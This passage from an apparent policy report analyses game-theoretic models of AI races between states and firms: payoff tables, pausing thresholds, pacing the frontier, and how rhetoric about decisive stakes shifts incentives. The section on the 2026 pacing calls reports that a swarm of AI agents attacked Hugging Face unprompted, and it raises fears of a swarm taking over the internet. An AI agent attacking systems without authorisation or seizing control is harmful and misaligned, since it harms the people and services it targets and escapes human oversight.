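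Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a state races despite these dangers. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction, holding back carries twice the risk of the worst outcome, so they build. They would hold back if they put the chance of a Chinese project below 10%. They would also hold back if they considered Chinese dominance less than about 44% as bad as extinction, assuming that a Chinese project carried the same 10% risk of losing control.

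In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start from the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and revise them in two steps. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that is at least as good as the most competent people at every cognitive task.

| Outcome for a state | As supporters of racing see it | After counting the dangers of a race | After doubting a decisive advantage |
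| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They assign a lower value to a mutual race partly because making AI follow its developers' intentions would remove only one of the five catastrophic risks they list, leaving others such as deliberate misuse and preventive war. Speed also hurts safety research. If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers can use each generation of AI for only half as long before a more capable one replaces it.

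Racing alone is less valuable if a small lead is not enough to dominate other states. A state might need to be many generations of AI ahead, and its rivals can steal or copy its models. Sudden progress from AI improving AI could create such a lead, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. With the payoffs in the last column, however, racing still never does worse than holding back. If its rival holds back, a state gets 3 whether or not it races, but if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A state with any doubt that its rival will hold back would therefore race. Holding back can be the better choice only if racing against a rival that holds back is worth less than 3. If it were worth 2, a state should hold back when it thinks its rival is more than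 50% likely to do the same.

A good reason to make that further cut is that a lone racer can also lose control of its AI, while the table counts the extra danger only when both states race. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that extinction may be much worse than they imply. They also argue that a state should not treat its rival's choice as fixed, because racing makes the rival more likely to race. Threatening to sabotage a rival's project might slow both sides for a while, but they warn that it could escalate to nuclear war.

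### The reply from supporters of racing

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes two people who think restraint would fail even between governments that fear a disaster. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that governments worried enough to want a treaty would also realise that falling months behind could mean falling behind for good. Each would be tempted to break the treaty and would expect the other to do the same. Hunter Ash added in 2026 that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and so can retaliate if attacked, but that building superintelligence amounts to using it, so a state that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash thinks deterrence therefore fails unless the probability of disaster is well above 50%.

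The 50% figure is too high for anyone who thinks a disaster would be worse than victory would be good. If victory is worth W, a disaster does harm D and the probability of disaster is q, a lone racer expects (1 − q)W − qD, compared with 0 if nobody builds. Racing alone is worse than mutual restraint once q exceeds W/(W + D). This threshold is 50% when D equals W and 10% when D is nine times W.

The harm from losing doesn't appear in this formula, and the essay concludes that fear of defeat can't turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. But fear of defeat raises the trust a state needs before holding back. Suppose victory is worth 1, defeat −1 and disaster −9, the probability of disaster is 20% if either state races, and two racers are equally likely to win. If the rival races, racing gives −1.8 and holding back gives −2.6. If the rival holds back, racing gives −1 and holding back gives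 0. A state should hold back if it is at least 44% sure that its rival will. If defeat is worth −4, it has to be at least 67% sure.

Aschenbrenner's worry therefore still holds as a claim about trust. Two governments could both prefer a treaty to a race and still fail to keep one, because each would lose so much if the other cheated.

### How bad a disaster has to be

Roussel and colleagues work out when two states would choose to pause. A safe win is worth 1, a safe defeat 1 − W and a disaster −C, where W is now the winner's advantage. If C is 2, a disaster is twice as bad as a safe win is good. They assume that a winner has a 15% chance of causing a disaster if it raced and no chance if it paused. They based the 15% on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on this scale.

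A state's chance of winning depends on the capability gap, Δ, and on σ, which measures how much luck matters and is the inverse of decisiveness in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. At σ = 0.1, racing against a rival that pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by about 4.5.

With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, if one of two evenly matched rivals pauses, the other can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 82% by racing, a gain worth 0.318. But racing also brings a 12.3% chance that its own AI causes a disaster, which would replace a win worth 1 with a loss of C. The gain equals the expected loss when 0.123(1 + C) = 0.318, so a state pauses alongside a pausing rival once C reaches about 1.6.

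A state needs a much stronger reason to pause when its rival is racing. The rival will probably win, so pausing alone cuts the risk of disaster only from 15% to 12%. Pausing is then worthwhile only when C is at least 8.9.

The general conditions, where B = 0.15/σ and q is now the other state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, are:

- pause if the rival pauses: C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − exp(−B))q − 1
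- pause if the rival races: C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(exp(B) − 1)q − 1

These conditions divide the possibilities into what Roussel and colleagues call four worlds. In "preemption", the only equilibrium is for both to race. In "trust", both racing and both pausing are equilibria. In "subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races. In "safe harmony", the only equilibrium is for both to pause. Putting numbers into the conditions gives these borders:

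| Winner's advantage (W) | Luck (σ) | Gap (Δ) | Preemption if C is below | World in between | Harmony if C is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.6 | Trust | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.4 | Subversion | 3.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | Trust | 5.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Subversion | 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | Trust | 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | Subversion | 1.6 |

A wider gap between rivals can make a pause more or less likely. With W = 1, σ = 0.1 and C = 3, level rivals could both pause if they trusted each other, but with a gap of 0.2 the laggard races whatever the leader does. If C is 5, level rivals might still race out of mistrust, but with a gap of 0.2 the only equilibrium is for both to pause. An export control that widens the gap could therefore either rule out an agreement or make trust unnecessary, depending on how much the laggard fears a disaster.

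A smaller winner's advantage lowers every border, and so does more luck (σ). In the model's formulas one of the two states always wins, so σ measures only how unpredictable the winner is. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but the model does not show that such uncertainty would favour a pause.

When both states "pause" in the formulas, one of them still ends up with safe superintelligence, so the results support careful development by both sides more directly than they support a permanent ban.

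Both conditions depend on W and C only through the ratio W/(1 + C), which is enmity on a scale where a disaster is worth 0 and a safe win 1. For level rivals with σ = 0.1, the trust world covers enmity from about 0.10 to 0.39. An advocate can move a state towards restraint by making disaster seem worse or defeat seem milder, and the two are interchangeable in this model.

Roussel and colleagues think a pause is becoming more plausible because polls, open letters and new government institutes show growing concern. Much of this evidence is about how likely a disaster is, but their model fixes the likelihood and varies how bad the disaster would be. The likelihood matters at least as much as the severity. If the risk from racing were 30% and the gain in speed stayed the same, level rivals with W = 1 and σ = 0.1 could both pause once C reached 0.3. With a risk of 5%, C would have to reach 6.8.

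### Racing despite a shared disaster

By contrast, in the model in Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), fear of disaster does not stop rivals from racing, no matter how bad the disaster would be.

Suppose AGI is worth 30 to whoever deploys it first, costs 10 to deploy, and works safely 80% of the time. Otherwise it causes a disaster and each player loses 100. The first to deploy expects 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 100 − 10 = −6. Its rival expects −20, because it suffers any disaster but gets nothing from a safe AI. Both would rather deploy first than let the other do it. The expected loss from disaster is 20 for each player whoever deploys, so it cancels out of the comparison. This would be true even if each player lost 1,000 in a disaster.

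With these numbers, each player prefers deploying first to coming second once AGI is worth more than 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only above 37.5. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", and it widens as the disaster gets worse.

The comparison leaves out the possibility that neither player deploys, which is worth 0 to each. If both try to deploy at once and a coin toss decides who goes first, each expects −13. Each player then does best to match its rival, by waiting if the rival waits (0 rather than −6) and deploying if the rival deploys (−13 rather than −20). The same payoffs therefore produce a trust dilemma, in which a player should wait if it is more than 54% sure that its rival will. If a disaster means a loss of 200 instead of 100, that threshold falls to 21%, so greater fear of disaster does encourage restraint.

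Tan models a race already under way, in which each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. He contrasts this with a RAND Corporation model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states can still choose whether to race and mutual restraint can be stable. The models differ more about whether a player thinks it can avoid the danger by waiting than about the danger itself. A government that is certain its rival will deploy has no reason to let fear of disaster slow it down.

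Tan would therefore change the prize as well. In the example, if the loser received 40% of the value of a safe AGI, neither player would want to rush until AGI was worth 62.5, the value at which deployment also becomes worthwhile for the two players together. Charging the deployer a penalty of twice the cost of the disaster would have the same effect, but no company or state could pay that for a global catastrophe.

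### Keeping pace with safety

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", meaning slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published later that month, examines when competing firms would slow down without government intervention.

In the model, the safety threshold rises at a constant rate g, and a firm at full speed advances at rate 1. Once the more advanced firm passes the threshold, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can happen at any moment. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β.

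If both firms race at full speed, their profits grow at rate α − β. If both advance at speed g, they stay on the threshold and profits grow at only g(α − β), but there is no danger. Suppose the hazard, λ, which is the rate at which disaster strikes, is constant above the threshold. For two firms that start level on the threshold and discount future profits at rate r, the two paths are worth

racing: 1/[r + λ − (α − β)], and pacing: 1/[r − g(α − β)].

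Joint pacing is therefore at least as good as joint racing when λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β). If g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.04, the threshold is 0.02, or about a 2% chance of disaster per period.

Below that line, permanent pacing is not an equilibrium, because either firm could gain by racing. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing and racing are both equilibria between that line and an upper limit of (1 − g)α, which is 0.05 if α is 0.10 and β is 0.06. When the hazard exceeds the upper limit, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm with a small lead would rather slow down for a while even if its rival never did. The upper limit depends on α but not β, because a firm that slows down by itself gives up its own growth without slowing its rival.

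Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two limits fall to 0.008 and 0.02, so a hazard of 0.03 moves from the middle region into the region where only pacing is stable. But research that only lowers the danger of outrunning the threshold can have the opposite effect. If g stays at 0.5 and the hazard falls from 0.03 to 0.015, pacing stops being an equilibrium. This effect resembles the risk compensation in Stafford and colleagues' model.

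Joint pacing is harder to sustain when progress is hidden, and the difficulty depends on how long it takes a rival to see that progress. With the same growth rates, g = 0.5, a discount rate of 0.10 and a hazard of 0.03, joint pacing can last only if the delay is shorter than about 4.8 periods. If the hazard is 0.025, the limit falls to about 2.2 periods, so firms that see less danger need a shorter delay to sustain pacing. Above the upper limit on the hazard, pacing can survive any delay, although joint racing remains possible. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the firms could shorten the delay by reporting progress before release.

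The players in the model are profit-maximising firms, but Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. States may care more about relative power, which would make β almost as large as α. If α is 0.10 and β is 0.09, the lower limit falls to 0.005 and the upper limit stays at 0.05. Bitter rivals could then sustain joint pacing at low levels of danger, because a joint race gains them little. They could also stay stuck in a race over a wider range of danger levels. But the model has no final victory, so it fits a long contest for advantage better than a race that one side expects to win for good.

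### Convincing a rival that the winner will hold back

How much a laggard fears losing depends on what it expects the winner to do. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They mainly worry that a frightened rival might start a preventive war, but note that the same fear could lead it to develop AI recklessly.

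In the model, a leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. The leader can send a costly signal, and the rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival does not attack, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

A promise reassures the rival only if the leader would lose at least as much by breaking it as an aggressive leader would gain from domination. The promise works by making domination unprofitable. It doesn't reveal the leader's intentions, since an aggressive leader would make the same promise to avoid a war. Spending money in advance doesn't reassure the rival at all, because an aggressive leader gains more from avoiding a war than a restrained one does and would therefore spend at least as much.

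A large enough penalty is hard to find. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries may be unable to punish a state that dominates them. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country able to seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. They consider this speculative, partly because a dominant state might take the chips back.

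Even a sincere leader may change their mind or lose office, so a promise of restraint may not hold. If the rival would lose 10 from a war and 100 from being dominated, it stays peaceful only if it thinks the chance of domination is at most 10%. But the rival may also doubt that a decisive advantage is possible. Suppose it puts that chance at 50%, the chance that the United States would then get the advantage first at 40%, and the chance that American leaders would then exploit it at 40%. The overall chance of domination is 8%, which is low enough to prevent an attack. Imperfect promises may therefore be enough to keep the peace if nobody convinces the rival that American dominance is coming.

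Reassurance could also make a pause easier. In Roussel and colleagues' model, with σ = 0.1 and a gap of 0.2, if a credible American promise led China to estimate the winner's advantage at 0.7 instead of 1, China would pause alongside the United States once C reached 2.2 instead of 3.6.

### Whose beliefs have to change

The laggard is usually harder to persuade than the leader. With a gap of 0.2, W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the leader in Roussel and colleagues' model pauses even against a racing rival once it thinks C is at least 1.4, while the laggard keeps racing until it thinks C is at least 3.6. If advocates persuade only the leader, the risk of disaster falls from 15% to about 6%, but the laggard's chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%. A stable pause needs a laggard that is more afraid of disaster, less afraid of defeat, or both. If the United States leads, advocates therefore need to persuade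 the Chinese government as well as the American one.

When rivals are closely matched, both governments may already fear a disaster enough to prefer a pause. Each then has to believe that the other is also afraid and would hold back. Officials therefore need some way to show their concern to the other side, and inspectors need to be able to detect hidden progress quickly. The same applies to executives who set the pace of development at rival firms.

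Restraint also depends on whose AI each side fears. In Tan's example, a player thinks its own AI would be safe 80% of the time and its rival's only 70%. If it expects the rival to deploy, it would rather deploy first, even if AGI were worth almost nothing, to prevent the more dangerous launch. Tan calls this extra incentive the saviour premium, and it grows with how bad the player thinks a disaster would be. Advocates who persuade a government that AI is dangerous mainly in its rival's hands may therefore speed up the race, while a government that also distrusts its own AI has more reason to hold back. Whether public warnings change leaders' beliefs in either direction is a separate question.

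## Talk of decisive stakes and its effect on the incentive to race

Public arguments about AI can be about the prize, the rival or the danger. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, all three affect a single parameter, enmity (e), so a speech that combines them can raise or lower it.

### How a message enters the model

Suppose a government values its own safe victory at V and a disaster at −D. A rival's safe victory would leave it worse off than its own by L, which is the winner's advantage, so that outcome is worth V − L. Victory and disaster lie V + D apart, and defeat costs L of that distance, so

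e = L/(V + D).

This is the ratio W/(1 + C) from Roussel and colleagues' model, except that the value of victory can also change. Talk of decisive stakes raises V and L, and warnings of catastrophe raise D.

The table works through five sets of beliefs. The formula and figures were derived for this report from Armstrong and colleagues' model, and the values of V, L and D are invented. The disaster risk assumes µ = 0.5 and two teams, neither of which knows its own or the other's capability. The last column shows how sure a player must be that its rival will be careful before care becomes the better choice. It uses the game in which each player chooses to be careful or hasty, and assumes that haste works safely 70% of the time.

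| What both governments believe | V | Value of a rival's win (V − L) | D | e | Disaster risk | Trust needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before any message | 10 | 4 | 10 | 0.30 | 17% | 41% |
| Victory brings more | 13 | 4 | 10 | 0.39 | 36% | 57% |
| A rival's victory is worse | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.45 | 44% | 68% |
| AI brings more to winner and loser alike | 13 | 7 | 10 | 0.26 | 4% | 35% |
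| Victory brings more and disaster is worse | 13 | 4 | 30 | 0.21 | 0% | 27% |

The sentence "AI is powerful and dangerous" raises both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction. The speaker hopes to move listeners from the first row to the last, where the risk falls from 17% to 0%. If listeners take in only "powerful", they move to the second row, and the risk rises to 36%. Assuming these are the only two outcomes and both governments react the same way, the speaker lowers the average risk only if listeners are more than 54% likely to take in both claims.

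A weak warning isn't enough either, because once a listener has accepted the bigger prize, D has to rise from 10 to 17 just to bring enmity back to 0.30. A message that makes all the stakes sound twice as large leaves enmity unchanged, since 12/40 equals 6/20. Enmity falls only if the distance between victory and disaster grows by a larger percentage than the cost of losing.

Advocates can also stress the benefits of AI without raising enmity. In the fourth row, governments believe that the loser would gain as much from better AI as the winner would, so V rises while L stays at 6, and the risk falls to 4%.

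### Winner's advantage, enmity and trust

Rhetoric about an AI race can make winning look more valuable, make the rival look more threatening, or convince one side that the other is already racing. People who argue about this rhetoric often treat these effects as one, although they differ in size and need different remedies.

The winner's advantage is 9 in both the second and third rows, up from 6, but enmity is higher in the third. When a government sees its own victory as more valuable, it also has more to lose from an accident, which offsets part of the extra incentive to hurry. There is no such offset when the only change is that the rival's victory looks worse. In this model, a speech about what China would do with AI is therefore more dangerous than a speech about what AI would do for America, even if both raise the winner's advantage equally.

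Rendall and colleagues quote an extreme case, the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Taken literally, it means that L is larger than V + D, so enmity is above 1.

Telling a government that its rival is racing doesn't change V, L or D, but it lowers the government's estimate of how likely the rival is to be careful. With the beliefs in the first row, a government will be careful if that estimate is at least 41%. A government that starts at 50% will therefore be careful, but if a speech lowers its estimate to 35%, it will hurry, much as the United States did when it believed in a missile gap. A bigger prize can also make the government hurry, even if its estimate stays at 50%, because it raises the threshold to 57%.

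Evidence that a short lead doesn't bring dominance makes the winner's advantage look smaller, and credible promises about how a winner would behave reduce enmity. Neither does much to reassure a government that believes its rival is racing. That government needs inspections or some other proof of what its rival is doing.

In a 2018 conference paper, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made an early case against describing AI development as a race. They argued that such talk could do harm even if no race existed, because it makes safety harder to discuss openly and could start a race. They thought an actual race would add pressure to cut corners and raise the risk of conflict, and that a victory could concentrate power in a very small group. They wanted researchers to help describe AI in ways that encourage collaboration.

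Ó hÉigeartaigh has since concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States. Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, compare the technology companies' lobbying with earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and a stake in confrontation exaggerated foreign threats. If he is right, the rhetoric has worked partly by spreading a false belief that China is racing. Rendall and colleagues think China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold, which could make the belief true.

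### What Washington kept before 2026

In his essays of June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to be decisive and thought its developers might lose control of it. He concluded that the United States should compete fiercely for a lead, use part of that lead for safety work when it mattered, and then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength.

Rendall and colleagues object that this plan relies on Washington wanting such a regime. In their view, the Trump administration has announced that it seeks global dominance in AI and has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what its makers intend. A reader in government could easily accept everything Aschenbrenner wrote about what the winner would gain and ignore what he wrote about how to use the lead.

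The administration titled its 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race" and has cited the risk of falling behind competitors as a reason to oppose regulation. This fits the second row of the table. It doesn't show that the administration got the idea of a race from people worried about safety, since Washington had plenty of other reasons to see China as a rival.

Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*, from February 2024, blames think tanks linked to effective altruism for using their access to the Biden White House to cast AI as a new arms race. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good, often over the very long term. The article's main example is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which received money from the movement's largest funder, Open Philanthropy. White House officials who had worked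 there were well placed to shape the October 2022 chip controls, and had already spoken of using export rules to slow China's progress in AI. This is good evidence of access but weaker evidence of influence, because the same officials might have wanted the controls wherever they had worked before.

Washington hasn't always acted as if the stakes were decisive, either. Rendall and colleagues note that it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which would be odd for a government that thought a few months' lead would settle the future. Some people who work on AI policy think officials mostly see an ordinary technology race over exports and economic strength, not a struggle for survival. If so, official speeches imply higher values of V and L than the ones officials act on.

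### The 2026 calls to pace the frontier

Much louder warnings came from inside the companies in 2026. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research could outpace people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately setting the pace of AI development. The statement mentions competitive pressure on every company and country but names no rival.

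John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that the others know it, and rivals in a trust dilemma lack this kind of knowledge.

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) made the call that several company leaders then backed. Amodei gave two reasons: AI's growing ability to build its successors had sharply accelerated progress since about the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that was no better aligned could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

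His plan has three steps. First, each company lets outside evaluators work inside it with employee-like access, which Anthropic committed to doing whether or not others followed. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

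Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the call the same day (Murphy 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). *Cooperating against Catastrophe* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon joined them. It also reports critics' main complaint that government intervention could mostly protect the profits of established firms.

In his essay, Amodei also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would put the United States and the world in "grave danger", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and promised that pacing would not make the United States lose its lead. In January, he had similarly written that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe,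 in an essay summarised in Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast coming changes*.

The September essay therefore raised the cost of losing and the cost of disaster together, in front of the two audiences that matter most.

### How Trump responded

The next day, President Trump, worried about giving up America's edge over China, told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He accepted that AI needed some regulation but gave no details. He blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who he said were describing things that would not happen, and he suggested that winning would itself help with the risks.

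In his remark to reporters, he appears to have kept the first half of the message and ignored the second. The remark is weak evidence that the essay made him do so, because his administration had already talked about winning the race for more than a year. It also doesn't show what he would have said if the essay hadn't mentioned China. An experiment that gave similar officials different versions of the message would be much better evidence.

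His remarks were also a poor guide to what his administration did next. It set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, around the time of Xi Jinping's state visit in late September. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with AI companies, it advocated industry-wide steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators. Amodei (2026) welcomed both in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The warnings may have helped, but AI was likely to come up at the summit anyway, and the OpenAI incident had given officials a separate reason to act.

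### How Beijing read the same essay

Chinese officials and state media responded mainly to the part about China. According to ABC News, a foreign ministry spokesman said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. The state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China.

China's commerce ministry took Amodei's blog post as further proof that the United States wants technological hegemony in AI. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, remarks that the ministry treated one executive's personal post as though it were White House policy. American advocates may therefore intend a speech to persuade the US government, while the Chinese government takes it as a statement of US intentions.

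Three Chinese researchers gave the Global Times more detailed objections. Xiang Ligang, who follows technology policy, said that Amodei admits pacing will eventually need China's cooperation, yet wants to restrict its chips, computing power and models to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company stops being an ordinary business and becomes "strategic infrastructure". If Chinese leaders agree with Liu, talk of decisive stakes gives them a reason to back their own laboratories as they would a defence industry.

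Lizzi Lee, an American analyst at the Asia Society Policy Institute, raised the same difficulty as Xiang. She told reporters that Beijing would naturally ask what cooperation on safety looks like when the other side is also restricting China's computing power.

Beijing objected to containment, but none of these people rejected the idea that AI is dangerous. The foreign ministry said all parties should work together on AI, and the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system for managing AI security risks. The effect of Amodei's words is also hard to separate from the effect of American policy, because he was asking for actual restrictions, and three US security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "malicious" copying of American models days earlier.

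How Beijing interprets this talk is especially important because, with public information, the laggard's enmity determines the leader's safety level. With a capability gap of 0.2 and the beliefs in the table, the leader's safety level rises from 0.67 to 0.96 if Beijing's beliefs shift from the first row to the last. If Beijing instead concludes that an American victory would be worse than it had thought, as in the third row, the level falls to 0.44, however seriously Washington takes the danger.

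In his November essay, Amodei still wanted both coordination with China and firm export controls, and he wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". An advocate has an obvious reason to say this in Washington, where Trump had answered a call for slower development by talking about the lead over China. Americans might stop listening to an advocate who left out the stakes, but mentioning them makes the Chinese audience more suspicious.

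### Could raising the alarm backfire?

People who want slower AI development disagree about whether campaigning for it does more good than harm. Those who worry about a backlash often point to the field's history. Early writers on AI risk warned that powerful AI could kill everyone. Many readers decided that nobody should build it, but a few decided that they had better build it themselves, and the race between today's companies followed. Governments could split in the same way, and they have far more money and force than a start-up. Politicians are also used to thinking about rivals, and few have spent years on the arguments about AI risk.

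A more detailed version of the worry is that a little awareness of superintelligence may be worse than none. A government that has barely thought about superintelligence may still slow AI down for ordinary reasons, such as voters' fears about jobs, fraud or their children. It may also come to fear AI itself. But once officials start thinking about decisive military advantage, they may see China as the threat, and national security tends to override other concerns. They will favor restraint again only if they also conclude that superintelligence would endanger whoever built it, as *The Manhattan Trap* argues.

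Even that last step could easily fail, because officials may race anyway if they think they can protect their data centres from attack or suspect that China has hidden some of its own.

Along this path, the risk in the table rises from 17% in the first row to 36% in the second, then falls to 0% in the last. An advocate who can move a government only as far as the second row should therefore not try, unless the initial risk is so high that the increase makes little difference.

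The same people warn that the effect of an accident depends on what the public blames. An accident leads to restraint if people blame the AI, but if they blame terrorists, China or one careless company, they may conclude that they need better AI sooner. Amodei seems to have had this in mind when he wrote that it would be a mistake to dismiss the attack on Hugging Face as the failure of a single company, and that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

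Defenders of public warnings reply that governments and companies already know the stakes. If both governments already hold the beliefs in the second row, a warning that raises D from 10 to 30 lowers the risk from 36% to 0% without making the prize look much bigger to them. Defenders add that only governments can make a treaty, so advocates have to talk to them at some point. Some also expect government projects to slow the race by dividing the available talent and chips among more teams, though in Armstrong and colleagues' model more teams usually make the race more dangerous.

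Others argue that only alarm changes policy. Nuclear accidents led governments to restrict nuclear power far more than the harm justified, so a frightening event can change policy without a careful argument for the change. The hotline and the White House accord partly support this view, since both came within weeks of the most prominent warnings so far, even if the warnings were not the only cause.

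People who worry that talk of decisive stakes encourages racing have a fair answer to the claim that governments already know the stakes. Awareness is a matter of degree, and a government that already calls AI a race can still spend much more on it or put its army in charge. These critics also expect a treaty to gain only a few years, which limits how much harm is worth risking to get one.

Much of this disagreement depends on which government an advocate has in mind. A president who says that whoever wins AI wins already sees the prize as decisive, so in Washington a warning he believes can now do more good than harm. This is less clear in Beijing. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, so American talk of decisive victory could still change many minds there. The safest warnings for that audience would stress how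 bad a disaster would be without saying who has to win. *Pacing the Frontier* comes closer to this than Amodei's essays do.

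## One country's safety rules while others race

Most AI rules that advocates propose would bind only some of the racers. A national law covers companies in one country, and a company's pledge covers only that company.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a safety rule that binds only the leading team can raise the risk of disaster. In the earlier example, the teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, with public information and an enmity of 1. Without any rules, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. If a law requires only the leader to keep a safety level of at least 0.5, and the leader does no more than that, it scores 1.0. The laggard can then win with a safety level just below 0.2, and the risk rises to 80%. If the same minimum binds both teams, the laggard can score at most 0.7, so the leader can raise its safety level to 0.8 and still win, and the risk falls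 to 20%. A one-sided rule that demanded full safety would lower the risk to 30%, but the laggard would still win. These are new calculations from the model, not published results.

Two papers by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, make a similar comparison over time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* covers rival laboratories in one country, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) adds a foreign rival.

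### A dangerous period

Both papers model the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Laboratories divide their computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. The rate at which disaster strikes is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × F′] × exp(−S),

where F is capability, F′ is how fast it rises and S is accumulated safety knowledge. The term h is the danger of having a system of that capability in use, and k is the danger of training a stronger one. A slower laboratory reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends more months there. In the baseline, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level by 64%, which usually makes delay worthwhile.

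At full speed, a laboratory spends half its computing power on capability research and 5% on safety. The period then lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of disaster, most of it in the last three months. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of laboratories (three) come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group offered these figures only "for the sake of example".

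### Three laboratories and a common rule

In the model of rival laboratories, a disaster at any of the three laboratories ruins them all. Without a disaster, each keeps its business, and one also wins a prize worth three times as much as that business. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning against that rival by 2.5.

Suppose that a month's delay at every laboratory would lower the total hazard by V. If only one of N laboratories delays, the hazard falls by V/N. That laboratory also loses r because its profits arrive later, and κ(N − 1)π/N because its odds of winning fall. Here κ measures how much the prize depends on speed, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. Multiplying by N, the laboratory accepts the delay only if

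V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, a month's delay has to lower the hazard by about 8.3%. A common rule delays everyone equally, so nobody's odds change and the whole reduction in hazard counts. The condition then falls to V ≥ r = 0.25%.

| Case | Share of computing power for capability research | Months | Risk of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
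| Speed no longer affects who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Each laboratory counts all the danger it creates, but speed still helps win the prize | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

The second and third rows separate two reasons for racing: the prize for speed, and each laboratory's failure to count all the danger it creates. Removing the prize first closes 63 of the 69 percentage points of risk between racing and the common rule, or 91% of the gap. If each laboratory first counts all the danger, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the prize then closes only 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, the prize accounts for 65%. The order matters because the two reasons multiply. A laboratory that counts only a third of the danger gives every private gain from speed three times as much weight relative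 to the danger. A windfall clause weakens the pull of the prize, while liability for accidents makes a laboratory count more of the danger.

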